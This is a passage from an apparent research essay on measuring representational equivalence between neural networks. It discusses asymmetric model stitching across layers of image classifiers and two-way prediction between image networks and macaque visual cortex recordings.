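F can work well inside B while G works badly inside A. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, with an ideal output stage and no limit on the translator's complexity, A's vectors can fully replace B's on a task exactly when they contain all the information about the task that B's vectors contain. For B's vectors to replace A's, they must contain all the task information in A's. For example, a network's earlier layer can always replace the next one, because the network already computes the later layer from the earlier one, but the later layer can't fully replace the earlier one if it has discarded information the task needs.

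They tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Many pairs worked about equally well in both directions, but others worked much better in one direction. They therefore divide each stitched network's accuracy by the normal accuracy of the receiving network and report the lower of the two ratios. If F preserves 98% of B's accuracy and G preserves 60% of A's, the score is 0.60. Their most flexible translators were trained on classification accuracy, so Balogh and Jelasity's objection applies to those scores.

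The lower ratio is the right measure of whether two networks are equivalent, but it is too strict for someone who only needs F. Translating a wolf as "canine" works perfectly inside B, and G's failure to recover the wolf matters only to someone who wants to use G's output in A.

Comparisons between networks and brains usually rely on prediction, since researchers can't easily insert a translated vector into an animal's brain. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that image networks predict activity in macaque visual cortex much better than that activity predicts the networks' activity. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions, so the method alone doesn't produce the asymmetry.

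In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) reduced the asymmetry by training image networks to concentrate their variance in fewer directions. Recordings from 168 sites in macaque cortex then explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%. The harmonic mean of the variance explained in each direction rose from about 20% to 31%. They call the loss in the other direction modest, but it follows from these figures that the variance the network explained in the brain recordings fell from roughly 60% to 33%. A two-way score can therefore improve because one side has become simpler and easier to predict, even as translation in the other direction gets worse.
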